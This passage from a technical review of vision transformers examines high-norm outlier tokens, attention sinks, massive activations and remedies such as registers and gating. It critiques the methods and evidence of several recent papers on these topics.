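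The most striking result is PVT's perfect position accuracy, which Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute to convolutions in the architecture that preserve spatial layout. They suggest that PVT's outliers encode position. More simply, the same corner token may have the largest norm in every image, in which case a probe could achieve perfect accuracy by always predicting that corner. PVT's final grid has 7 × 7 = 49 tokens, so one token per image is 2.04% of the total, almost exactly the share that their cutoff selects. A map of where PVT's outliers fall would test this explanation.

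### What a top-2% cutoff does

Darcet and colleagues chose their norm cutoff of 150 from a distribution with two peaks. Baxevanakis and colleagues needed a rule for many models with different scales, so they counted the 2% of each model's tokens with the largest norms as outliers. This rule labels some tokens as outliers in every model, whether or not any tokens form a separate group. In DeiT3-S, for example, most norms lie between 200 and 900, with a tail that reaches 1,400, and any cutoff in that tail is arbitrary.

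Labelling a fixed share of tokens as outliers can also hide real differences. If only 0.5% of a model's tokens belong to the upper peak, three out of four tokens in the top 2% by norm are ordinary, and the averages for the "outliers" will mostly describe ordinary tokens. It would be safer to put the cutoff in the valley between the peaks, and to report no outliers where there is no valley.

DINOv2-S serves as a control because its token norms have no upper peak. The longest 2% of its tokens still have lower position accuracy than the rest (19.18% against 28.05%) and larger pixel errors. Longer vectors may therefore lose some local information even when the model does not reuse them for storage. Classification accuracy separates the models more clearly. The longest tokens outperform the rest by only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, compared with about 10 in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B and 18 in DINOv2-G.

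The same problem affects newer work. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) conclude that outlier tokens carry texture and background structure and matter little to the model. They treated the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms at layer 8 of DINOv2-S as outliers. That percentage comes from Darcet and colleagues, but neither earlier paper found true outliers in DINOv2-S, so the result may well describe ordinary tokens with slightly large norms.

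Their method has another problem. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token as a combination of a few learned features, and had a vision-language model describe the image patches where each feature was most active. If the storage hypothesis is right, an outlier token no longer describes its own patch, so a caption of that patch describes the image at the token's position, not the information the token holds.

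Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features from each token. This lowered the similarity of the model's representations by 0.31% for outliers and by 48.17% for registers in a second model. But removing the five least active features from the registers lowered it by nearly as much, 47.05%, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what those features represent. The autoencoder also reproduced the registers poorly, and replacing them with inaccurate copies may account for part of the drop.

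### Information that a probe can read

The classification tests show that a probe trained on labelled images can read an image's class from an outlier token. Under the storage hypothesis, the model also retrieves this information itself. A probe can't show that, because it is a new component with its own weights.

Suppose one component of a token is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A linear probe that reads this component will classify every image correctly. But if the key and value matrices of all later layers give that component a weight of zero, no other token receives the information, and the model's prediction from CLS would be the same without it. The token may have collected the information simply because it attends to much of the image.

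The probes also use tokens from the end of the network, after the last layer that could pass information from a patch token to CLS. Any retrieval must therefore have happened earlier, from vectors that these probes didn't use.

One result from OpenCLIP even hints against retrieval. Darcet and colleagues got a smooth map from the model's values, which suggested to them that the outliers lie in the value matrix's null space, the set of vectors it maps to zero. If this were exactly true, attention in that layer could carry nothing from an outlier to any other token, however much information a probe could read from the outlier.

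A probe's score also depends on the probe itself. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) predicted an image's average colour from DINOv2's patch tokens. The score (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.735 when they averaged the patches first, and 0.573 when a separate probe received every patch. The full set of patches contains all the information in their average, so the second probe presumably did worse because it had far more weights to fit. Adding the registers raised the two scores to 0.820 and 0.663. Drexlin and colleagues note that this measures how accessible the information is to their probe, not how much of it the patches contain.

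They also trained a decoder to rebuild images from patches and registers. When they combined the patches of an original image with the registers of a recoloured copy, the average colour of the result moved about halfway towards that of the copy. The decoder therefore uses the registers, but it learned to do so in separate training, so this doesn't show whether DINOv2's own layers use the same information.

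Even if they do, the information may duplicate what CLS already has. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on DINOv2's CLS token and average patch token, with and without the registers. Adding the registers slightly lowered accuracy in the small and base models (from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base model) and raised it by only 0.12 points in the large one.

Testing whether a model uses its outlier tokens requires changing them inside the model. Jiang and colleagues did this in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 by switching off the neurons that create the outliers. The model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images by comparing them with written class names fell from 71.3% to 55.6%, so it evidently depends on something that the outliers provide.

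They then left the neurons off and gave every attention head one extra key and one extra value, averaged over 1,000 images and the same for every input. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. A fixed vector can't summarise a particular image, so this model apparently needs the outliers' constant effect on attention but can classify just as well without their image-specific information. The experiment covers one model and one task, and other patch tokens may have taken over any storage once the outliers were gone. It also didn't test DINOv2-G, the model for which Darcet and colleagues proposed the storage hypothesis.

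## Attention sinks and what they do

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a fixed key and value restored OpenCLIP's accuracy, apparently by giving its heads somewhere to send their attention. Attention sinks can serve the same purpose in unmodified models. All sinks look alike on an attention map, but some greatly change the tokens that attend to them, while others hardly change them at all.

### How much attention makes a sink

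Fesser and colleagues call position s an ε-sink for a group of tokens if every token i in the group gives it nearly all of its attention:

A_is ≥ 1 − ε

For example, with ε = 0.1, each token in the group gives s at least 90% of its attention. The definition does not specify why the tokens do this.

Other researchers add up the columns of the attention matrix:

c_j = Σ_i A_ij

Each of the N rows of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the column sums average exactly 1 and none can exceed N. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink if its column sum is more than τ times the average. It mentions 1,000 as a value of τ used in earlier work, which only makes sense for long texts. No token in a 197-token image could qualify, because no column sum there can exceed 197.

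*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* (2026), a post self-published under the handle owenzlz, divides the largest column sum by the median. This ratio can make a sink seem stronger than it is. If one of 197 tokens receives half of every token's attention and the others share the rest equally, the ratio is 196. If that token's share rises to 90%, the ratio rises to 1,764.

A column sum also doesn't show which tokens attend to a given token. A token that receives half of each of the 197 tokens' attention has a column sum of 98.5, the same as one that receives all the attention of half the tokens and none from the rest. The difference matters because a head that updates some patches but not others would produce something like the second pattern.

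Su and colleagues add a second condition, that a sink token must carry little information. This is often plausible for background patches, but it fixes by definition how much information a sink carries, which researchers need to find out. A token that collected a summary of the image and passed it to every patch would meet the attention condition but fail this one.

### A head with nothing to add

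A head can leave a patch almost unchanged by attending to a token whose value vector is near zero. Fesser and colleagues call this an adaptive no-op. It is "adaptive" because the same head can update other patches normally.

A head could also output nothing by spreading its attention over values that cancel. Once it puts most of its weight on one token, though, too little weight remains elsewhere to cancel a large value. Let s be an ε-sink, let V be the length of the longest value vector, and let δ be the largest output that still counts as nothing. The output for token i splits into the sink's part and a remainder:

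o_i = A_is v_s + r_i

The other tokens share at most ε of the weight, so the remainder is no longer than εV. The sink's part is the output minus the remainder, so it can't be longer than the two lengths added together:

(1 − ε)|v_s| ≤ A_is |v_s| = |o_i − r_i| ≤ δ + εV

Dividing by 1 − ε gives the bound:

|v_s| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and V = 1, this is 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.17. If a sink takes 90% of the attention and the head's output is still close to zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about a sixth as long as the longest value vector in the head.

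At ε = 0.5 the bound is 1.1, which rules out nothing because no value vector is longer than 1. A token that receives half the attention could have a value vector of length 1 that the other tokens' value vectors cancel. Researchers often count tokens like this as sinks, and for those they have to measure the value vector.

Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors to see whether training finds the no-op solution. The head had to output zero for vectors with a positive component along a fixed direction and reproduce all the others. A head that always output zero would fail on half of the vectors. The trained head made one token's value almost zero and used that token as a sink. Sinks formed fastest when about half of the vectors required a zero output, and more slowly when few or nearly all of them did.

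In another version, the sequence included a spare token that the head was free to use as a sink. Vectors that needed no update gave it 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. After the head's output matrix, its value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Fesser and colleagues then altered the sink and measured the head's error on the task:

| Change to the sink | Error |
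|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove the attention to it | 0.144 |

The sink's value vector is normally close to zero. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector does a lot of damage, so the heavy attention does transmit whatever the sink holds.

### A head that gives every token the same thing

Now suppose the sink's value vector has an ordinary length. If every token gives nearly all its attention to s, token i receives approximately A_is v_s, which is a multiple of v_s. The matrix with these outputs as rows is therefore close to a rank-one matrix, in which all rows are multiples of a single vector. The remainders r_i from the other tokens generally keep its rank from being exactly one.

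Stable rank measures how close a matrix comes to this. If σ_1, σ_2 and so on are its singular values in descending order, then

stable rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, while three equal values give 3. A low stable rank shows that the head sends out a shared vector, but not that the vector is long enough to matter. Fesser and colleagues therefore combine stable rank with the value-norm ratio, which is the length of the sink's value divided by the average length of the other tokens' values in the same head. A ratio near 0 points to a no-op, while a ratio near 1 together with a stable rank near 1 points to a broadcast sink.

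Adding the same vector to every token preserves the differences between them. Adding (10, 0) to the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (11, 0) and (10, 1), which are as far apart as before. But their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.995, so a paper that measures only cosine similarity could report that the tokens had become nearly identical.

The toy task for broadcasting uses two layers. In each random sequence, one token is the source, and every token must add a rotated copy of it to itself:

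y_i = x_i + R x_source

R is a fixed rotation. The source is the token with the largest component along a fixed direction, so its position changes from sequence to sequence. The trained model attended heavily to the source, whose value vector was about as long as those of the other tokens. The broadcasting layer's update had a stable rank of about 1.

The follow-up experiment shows that ablation can mislead about which layer shares the source's content. In one trained model, both layers gave the source more than 90% of their attention. Setting the source's value to zero in the first layer raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, while doing so in the second raised it to 3.07, which would suggest that the first layer matters more. Fesser and colleagues then replaced the source's value with the one from a different sequence. In the second layer, this shifted every token's output towards the other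 sequence's content, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the expected shift. In the first layer, the similarity was only 0.16. The model's performance depended on the first layer's value for some reason, but the model shared the intended content through the second.

### Both kinds in pretrained models

Fesser and colleagues identified the token with the most incoming attention at each layer of DINOv2-L, DINOv2-G and a large OpenCLIP model. It was CLS in early layers and a patch in deeper layers. EVA Giant, another large vision transformer, showed the same shift, and OpenAI's large CLIP model showed a weaker version. Only some heads have sinks. In DINOv2-L, certain heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads never had one, so a map averaged over heads mixes heads that have sinks with heads that don't.

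The two diagnostics separated the sinks of DINOv2-G into two clusters. One lies mostly in the early and middle layers and has value-norm ratios below 0.2, as expected of no-op sinks. The other lies in deeper layers and has ordinary value norms and stable ranks close to 1. OpenAI's large CLIP model also has both clusters. The same bright patch may therefore have nearly opposite meanings in different layers of one model.

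Short sink values are also common in language models, where *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30. Fesser and colleagues count sinks with ratios below 0.2 as no-ops and those above 0.5 as broadcast sinks, and leave the rest unclassified. Some of the language-model medians would therefore be too high to count as no-ops.

The number of sinks counted also depends on how strict the rule is. Fesser and colleagues trained a ViT-Large with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method, and looked for sinks in the 368 heads after the first layer. When the rule required at least 90% of tokens to give the sink half of their attention, they found 0.25 no-op sinks and 0.09 broadcast sinks per image. When it required every token to do so, both numbers fell to 0.02. The strict rule excludes no-op heads that still update a few patches normally,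 so the looser one seems more appropriate, though it needs an arbitrary percentage.

### What the sinks pass on

Short values and low ranks are only correlational evidence of what a sink does, so Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks of pretrained vision transformers and measured the effect on the final patch tokens. As in the toy task, removing the values of no-op sinks made little difference, whereas removing the attention they receive was disruptive. Replacing a sink's value with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image, also had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value was far more disruptive.

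With broadcast sinks, by contrast, the final patch tokens changed substantially when Fesser and colleagues set the sink's value to zero or removed the attention to it. Replacing the value with a sink value from another photograph did much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. If the sink held a summary of the image, a summary of a different image should have been disruptive, so the sink in the tested heads apparently passes on much the same vector whatever the image shows.

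These sinks are closer to the bias term in a linear layer, a constant that the model adds to its result, so the name "broadcast" is slightly misleading because it suggests that they distribute information about the image. Their effect can still depend on the image, because each token i receives the constant v_s scaled by a weight A_is that can differ between tokens and between images. For example, the head may add a lot of the constant to patches of grass and little to patches of dog.

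Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that a vision transformer's sink tokens carry global information about the image, and that vision-language models need this information to reason effectively about pictures. This is compatible with the swap results. A vision-language model receives the sink token's whole vector and can process it with its own weights, whereas a head inside the vision transformer passes on only what its value matrix extracts, which is the part Fesser and colleagues tested.

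### Massive activations

The constant-bias interpretation is older than the broadcast experiments. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations, the individual numbers in a token's vector, are extremely large. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, a layer's output for a short sentence contains about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. These always appear in the same two components of the vector, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

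Setting those four numbers to zero where they first appear cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages over other texts left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the numbers being large, but not on their changing with the text.

Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, with fewer than four per image. These again appear in fixed components of the vector, but on patches that vary from image to image, and only in later layers. In CLIP, setting the two largest to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy significantly, but replacing them with their averages hardly changed it.

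This shows that the large numbers are constant, but a token in ViT-Large has 1,024 components and the experiment fixed only two of them. The rest could still hold a summary of the image, which is what Darcet and colleagues' classifiers detected in their outlier tokens. In the giant version of DINOv2 trained with registers, the massive activations appear only in one particular register, which also receives most of the CLS token's attention in the last layer. When Sun and colleagues replaced the entire contents of all registers, in every layer, with averages over 10,000 images, this model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%. In the three smaller versions it changed by at most 0.2 points. So the registers' image-specific content isn't needed for classification, although tasks that label each patch might depend on it more.

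Layer normalisation may explain how a token can contain a summary that heads barely pass on. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this in language models. For example, if a vector has 1,000 components, one of size 300 and the rest of size 1, normalisation shrinks it to a length of about 32, leaving the large component at about 31 and the others at about 0.1. A head then receives almost the same input from every token dominated by that component. A linear probe can make up for the shrinking by learning large weights for the small components.

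*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) traces these large activations to heads that learn to do nothing. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a head can only approach a no-op by raising the sink's score further above the rest. With 197 tokens, the sink's score must exceed the others by about 9.9 to leave them 1% of the attention between them, and by about 12.2 to leave them 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction requires widening the gap by another 2.3. Training therefore always favours a larger gap, and the large scores require large activations elsewhere in the network.

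Both teams tested their explanation by changing the attention mechanism. When Bondarenko and colleagues trained language and vision transformers whose heads could switch off more easily, the outlying activations were much smaller. Sun and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 language model an extra learned key and value, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. Adding an extra token to the input didn't remove them. The two explanations are compatible, because an extra value vector can act as a no-op if it is zero or as a bias if it has an ordinary length.

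### Position embeddings and the class embedding

A model's need for a sink doesn't determine which token becomes one. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* compares five model families and traces the sinks to position embeddings in all but CLIP, whose main sink has a different origin. The post hasn't been peer reviewed. Its figures for the growth of token norms are inconsistent, so its attention experiments are safer to rely on than those figures.

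In DINOv2, the sinks were the same four patches in the top left corner of every image. Their position embeddings are slightly longer than average and point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.68 among other positions. When the post's experiment swapped these embeddings with those of four central patches, the sinks moved:

| | Attention to the corner | Attention to the centre |
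|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.3 | 1.0 |
| Embeddings swapped | 1.7 | 79.8 |

The pixels stayed where they were, so in this model the position embedding determines where the sinks form. Setting all position embeddings to zero removed the sinks completely. Depth Anything V2, a depth-estimation model fine-tuned from DINOv2, has sinks in the same places.

In CLIP, the main sink in the early and final layers was CLS. The sink came from the class embedding, the learned vector that CLS starts with. Setting this vector to zero removed 99% of the attention to CLS, while removing CLS's position embedding changed it by 0.5%. In the middle layers, a few patches that varied with the image briefly attracted more attention than CLS. The post calls these patches completely non-functional because setting two, four or eight of them to zero didn't change classification accuracy.

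That conclusion is too strong. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* that when they removed the tokens with massive activations from a vision transformer, previously dormant tokens developed massive activations instead. A network with such a reserve of sinks can lose eight of them without losing accuracy and still need some. CLS also remained available as a sink in the post's experiment.

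SigLIP's sinks were four fixed patches in the bottom left corner. The post suggests that SigLIP needs patches as sinks because it has no CLS token. But DINOv2 has a CLS token and still uses corner patches, so the absence of CLS can't be the whole explanation.

DiT, a transformer that generates images by removing noise step by step, barely formed sinks. Its largest column sum was only 3.7 times the median, compared with 292 times in DINOv2. The post attributes this to learned factors that scale down what each layer adds, which would keep small differences between tokens from building up. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) found that massive activations in the diffusion transformers it studied appear in the same few components of all patch tokens. This suggests another explanation. If every key contains the same large component,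 it raises every score by about the same amount, which leaves the softmax output almost unchanged. The same reasoning would apply to the large MAE model, in which Sun and colleagues saw one component with large values in all tokens and no massive activations of the usual kind.

Some diffusion transformers do have sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identified tokens with unusually high attention in text-to-image models and suppressed their contribution at each step. This did less harm than one would expect if the most attended tokens were the most important. The two results may not conflict, because "unusually high" could describe a ratio of 3.7 as well as one of 292.

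The clearest account of a single sink comes from a language model. In GPT-2, the tokens in the second half of a text give 56% of their attention to the first position. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) replaced the first position's embedding with the second's, and the figure fell to 2%. When they erased the first word instead, the figure stayed at 56%. The position embedding produces the sink only after the first layer's MLP has transformed it. The transformed embedding matches a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, which is why so many different tokens attend strongly to the same position.

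Removing that constant reduced the attention to 25%, so it matters a great deal in GPT-2. But many models without such a constant still form sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks through different circuits, and the comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP suggests the same.

### Do large norms attract attention?

Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on certain tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. The post on vision transformers claims that this explanation is backwards. In the DINOv2 model it examines, the corner patches drew extra attention from the first layers, but their norms didn't jump until the MLP of layer 8. The post concludes that the position embeddings cause both the extra attention and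 the jump in norms.

The post's experiments at layer 9 test the length and direction of keys separately. Swapping the directions of sink and ordinary keys moved 99% of the attention, while swapping their lengths moved less than 2%. Making ordinary tokens 50 times as long didn't turn them into sinks. This last result is expected, because layer normalisation divides each token by its own size before the head computes a key.

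These experiments rule out length by itself, but a massive activation also changes a token's direction. Two vectors of 1,000 components, each +1 or −1 at random, have a cosine similarity of about 0. Setting the same component to 300 in both raises it to about 0.99. Multiplying a whole vector by 50 doesn't change its direction, so the post's inflation test provides little evidence about massive activations, which lengthen a vector by enlarging one or two components. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* observed the change of direction in LLaMA2-7B, where tokens that had differed pointed in nearly the same direction after the massive activations appeared.

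A construction by Fesser and colleagues shows how this can attract attention. Suppose a head compares tokens along a single direction. The sink's score is then

score = λσγ / √d

where λ is the query's component along that direction, γ is the sink's, σ is how strongly the head's query and key matrices respond to it, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. A network can raise the score through a larger σ or a larger γ. With layer normalisation, the second option has a limit. In the vector of 1,000 components, raising one from 1 to 300 increases its share of the normalised vector's length from 3% to 99%. Raising it from 300 to 3,000 adds almost nothing.

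Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the role of massive activations in GPT-2 by erasing the parts of the key matrices that read the three components where they occur. Attention to the first position fell from 56% to 37%, while erasing the parts that read three random components had no effect. So in GPT-2, massive activations attract attention through their direction and account for some of the sink, but not all.

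Massive activations may have contributed less to the sinks in the post's DINOv2 model. Before the jump in norms, the four corner tokens already had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with one another and only 0.19 with the other tokens. The jump raised the similarity among the corner tokens to 1.00. Position embeddings could have started the sinks, and the massive activations could then have strengthened them. Keeping the norms from growing in layer 8 and measuring the attention in layer 9 would show how much the massive activations contribute.

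### Fixed corners or redundant patches

The post's fixed corners seem to contradict Darcet and colleagues, who found their outliers on patches that resemble their neighbours. But the experiments used different models:

| Model | Where the sinks or outliers are | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Base | The same four corner patches in every image | *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* |
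| DINOv2, Large | Patches that vary with the image | Sun and colleagues |
| DINOv2, Giant | Mostly redundant patches, more often near the border | Darcet and colleagues; Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| CLIP, Base | CLS, and varying patches in the middle layers | *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* |
| CLIP, Large | Patches that vary with the image | Sun and colleagues |

The DINOv2 results are compatible if the location of sinks depends on patch content in larger models and on position in the Base model. Larger models may be better at identifying patches that can be overwritten with little loss, though nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

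Reports differ on whether the Base model has outlier norms. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in DINOv2 models larger than Base, while the post reports a large jump in norms at layer 8 of Base. The choice of layer could explain the difference. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues saw the largest norms drop in the last layer, and if the same happens in Base, a histogram of its final tokens would not show the outliers.

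Whether CLS is the sink also depends on the layer. Fesser and colleagues found that patches replace CLS as the sink in the deeper layers of large models, but in the post's CLIP, CLS becomes the sink again at the end. For SigLIP, the post describes sinks in fixed corners from layer 4 onwards, whereas the earlier study of a 27-layer SigLIP found that the most attended regions are the same for every image only in the first layer and vary in the last. The post doesn't give the size of its SigLIP, so these could be different networks.

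In ordinary photographs, it is hard to tell whether position or redundancy causes an outlier, because the corners usually show sky, wall or grass. An outlier in the top left corner could come from the patch's position embedding or from its redundant content. Swapping the position embeddings separates the two explanations, and in the Base model the sinks followed the embeddings. The same swap in DINOv2-G would show whether its outliers also move with the embeddings or stay on the redundant patches.

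## Removing artefacts, and whether a clean map is a truer one

Researchers can remove a bright patch of empty sky from an attention map by giving the model an extra token to use instead, making an edit that moves the outlier out of the image, or using a different attention mechanism that makes the sink unnecessary. Most of these methods produce cleaner maps, but for the last layer of the largest models, the cleaned map doesn't seem to be a better guide to what the output depends on.

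### Trained registers

Darcet and colleagues based their remedy on their storage hypothesis. If a network overwrites patch tokens because it lacks spare ones, it should stop when it has some. They therefore add a few tokens, called registers, to the sequence after the patch embedding. Each register starts, like CLS, as a learned vector that is the same for every image, but the model discards it at the end instead of using it as output. Four registers, the number they settled on, add less than 2% to the computation.

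They trained DeiT-III and OpenCLIP at Base size and DINOv2 at Large size, each with and without registers. The abnormally long patch vectors disappeared from all three. In the table, each cell gives the result without registers first and with registers second:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Labelling pixels (IoU) | Depth error | LOST on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
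| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

Adding registers hardly changes classification, but it improves object discovery by 15 points in DeiT-III and 20 in DINOv2. LOST, the object discovery method, builds its box around a single seed patch, so one odd patch in the background can spoil the result for a whole image. A method that labels every pixel is affected much less when 2% of the patches are bad. The other patches seem to stay the same, since a probe predicted their position with 66.3% accuracy without registers and 65.8% with them.

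OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers. LOST used OpenCLIP's values, which gave a smooth map even without registers, so registers had little to fix. DINOv2 with registers still scores below the original DINO's 61.9, but the comparison is only approximate because Darcet and colleagues adjusted LOST by hand, adding a constant to the dot products between patches.

The outliers' behaviour moved into the registers. In a DINOv2 model with registers, every abnormally long vector belongs to a register. A classifier for aircraft models reached 73.3% accuracy using an outlier token from a model without registers, and 71.1% using the register from a model with one. Using ordinary patches, it reached about 15% in both cases. Fesser and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in attention. In the giant DINOv2 with four registers, the registers receive nearly all the attention that had gone to sinks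 on patches and CLS. Most of these register sinks have short value vectors, like no-op sinks, and a smaller group has the signature of broadcast sinks.

A heatmap has no square for a register, just as it has none for CLS. The sink is still there, outside the frame.

The clean map also comes from a different network. Darcet and colleagues trained the versions with registers from scratch, so a map from DINOv2 with registers can't show what the bright spots obscured in the original DINOv2.

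### Moving outliers at test time

Jiang and colleagues add a register to a finished model without any training. They use the few MLP neurons that create the outliers, which they call register neurons, and find them as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark the patches whose norms exceed a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16).
2. For every MLP neuron in the layers before the outliers appear, average its activation over the marked patches.
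3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages (ten in OpenCLIP).

One method appends an extra token, initialised to zeros, to the image's tokens. For each register neuron, it takes the highest activation among all the tokens, copies it to the extra token and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier then forms on the extra token, and the image patches keep ordinary norms.

The published DINOv2-L exists both with and without trained registers, which allows a direct comparison:

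| DINOv2-L | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Labelling pixels (IoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 |
| Trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 |
| Test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 |

The test-time register matches trained registers at labelling pixels and estimating depth, but scores 0.4 points lower on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues also report a gain of about 20 points in object discovery over models without registers, and 5 points in segmentation from attention maps. OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching ImageNet images with class names stayed at 71.3% for the Base model and 76.4% for the Large one.

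These maps are easier to interpret than those from trained registers because the edit leaves the weights and accuracy unchanged, so the model classifies images in approximately the same way. Bright spots that vanish therefore came from the register neurons. Their position in the image was irrelevant to classification, but the outliers were still needed, since switching the neurons off without a replacement cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%.

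### Fine-tuning and last-layer repairs

SINDER, a 2024 method, fine-tunes DINOv2 on a smaller dataset. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, describe how it forces patch tokens to resemble their neighbours, which removes the long vectors without adding tokens. The resulting model performs well on tasks that need a prediction for each patch.

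With this remedy, the features are smooth partly because the training requires it. A patch of sky surrounded by sky should resemble its neighbours, and there the smoothness constraint probably restores what the outlier had overwritten. But a patch containing a small bird should differ from the sky around it, and if the feature map shows nothing there, either the image or the constraint could be the cause.

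Jiang and colleagues also mention that Nakamura and colleagues improved image clustering by modifying attention in the last layer during inference to suppress artefacts. This cleans the layer that most published maps show, but the outliers have already formed and affected earlier layers.

### Registers in current models

Meta's DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, keeps the trained registers. *DINOv3* (2025) compares three remedies on a model with about 7 billion parameters: adding four registers, and changing the attention computation with either an attention bias or value gating. The attention bias left some high-norm patches. Value gating removed the clear outliers but raised patch norms in general. Registers, the oldest of the three remedies, worked best at this scale, removing the outliers and also improving ImageNet accuracy.

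DINOv3 also adds a new training loss, Gram anchoring, to address a different problem. During long training, the patch features become worse at tasks that need local detail. The loss pushes the dot products between all pairs of patch features in an image towards those from an earlier checkpoint of the teacher. This constrains how similar the features are to one another but still allows the vectors themselves to change.

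Patches can keep their similarities to one another without keeping their local content. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares standard Gram anchoring with a version that starts from a DINO checkpoint. In ViT-Base, that version was much better at matching the same point across two views of a scene, but it had mixed effects on how well a probe could recover a patch's appearance. In ViT-Large, it made appearance easier to recover in deep layers but did not consistently improve matching. A clean similarity map from DINOv3 is therefore weak evidence that each patch still describes its own part of the image.

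Some newer models give registers a specific function. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from several images, using a vision transformer that starts from DINOv3's weights. It adds sixteen registers per image, and in a quarter of the layers that connect the images, only the registers may exchange information. This restriction reduced computation in the main network by about 23% with no measurable loss in performance, but applying it to all of those layers reduced performance considerably. Unlike DINOv2's registers, which could hold a constant, these must carry image-specific information, because nothing else passes between images in the restricted layers.

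### Gating and a global pathway

Fesser and colleagues tried to remove the reasons for having sinks. A no-op sink lets a head add nothing, so they used gating, which lets a head do the same without needing a token with an empty value. The model computes a set of numbers between 0 and 1 from each token's vector and multiplies the heads' outputs for that token by them.

For broadcast sinks, they built a separate route, the global pathway. Leaving out normalisation, it works like this:

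g = Σ_j π_j W_V x_j

update_i = γ_i W_O g

The weights π_j sum to 1 and pool all the tokens into a single vector g. Every token then receives g, scaled by its own factor γ_i between 0 and 1. Because g isn't a token in the sequence, no token can attend to it and it can't become a sink.

The model may ignore the new route. In the toy task where every token needs a copy of one source, attention to the source stayed at 0.91 after they added the pathway. They therefore penalised the share of the attention update that is common to all tokens:

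penalty = |average update|² / average of |update|²

The penalty is 1 if two tokens both receive (1, 0), and 0 if one receives (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). With this penalty, the highest attention to any token in the toy task fell to 0.06 and the error stayed about the same.

They then trained four versions of ViT-Large with LeJEPA for 50 epochs. The table gives sinks per image, followed by the scores of linear probes on the frozen features:

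| Version | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K (IoU) | VOC 2012 (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gating | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gating, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

Counting sinks is evidently a poor way to judge features. The version with the fewest sinks has by far the worst features. The gated version has many more sinks than the baseline, yet its features are about as good.

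Fesser and colleagues attribute this to the loss of computations that sinks support. The penalty discourages attention from adding any shared component to all tokens, even when it is useful, and the pathway offers only one shared vector per layer as a substitute. Without a gate, the heads also have no direct way to do nothing. Adding the gate restored the scores, which fits this explanation.

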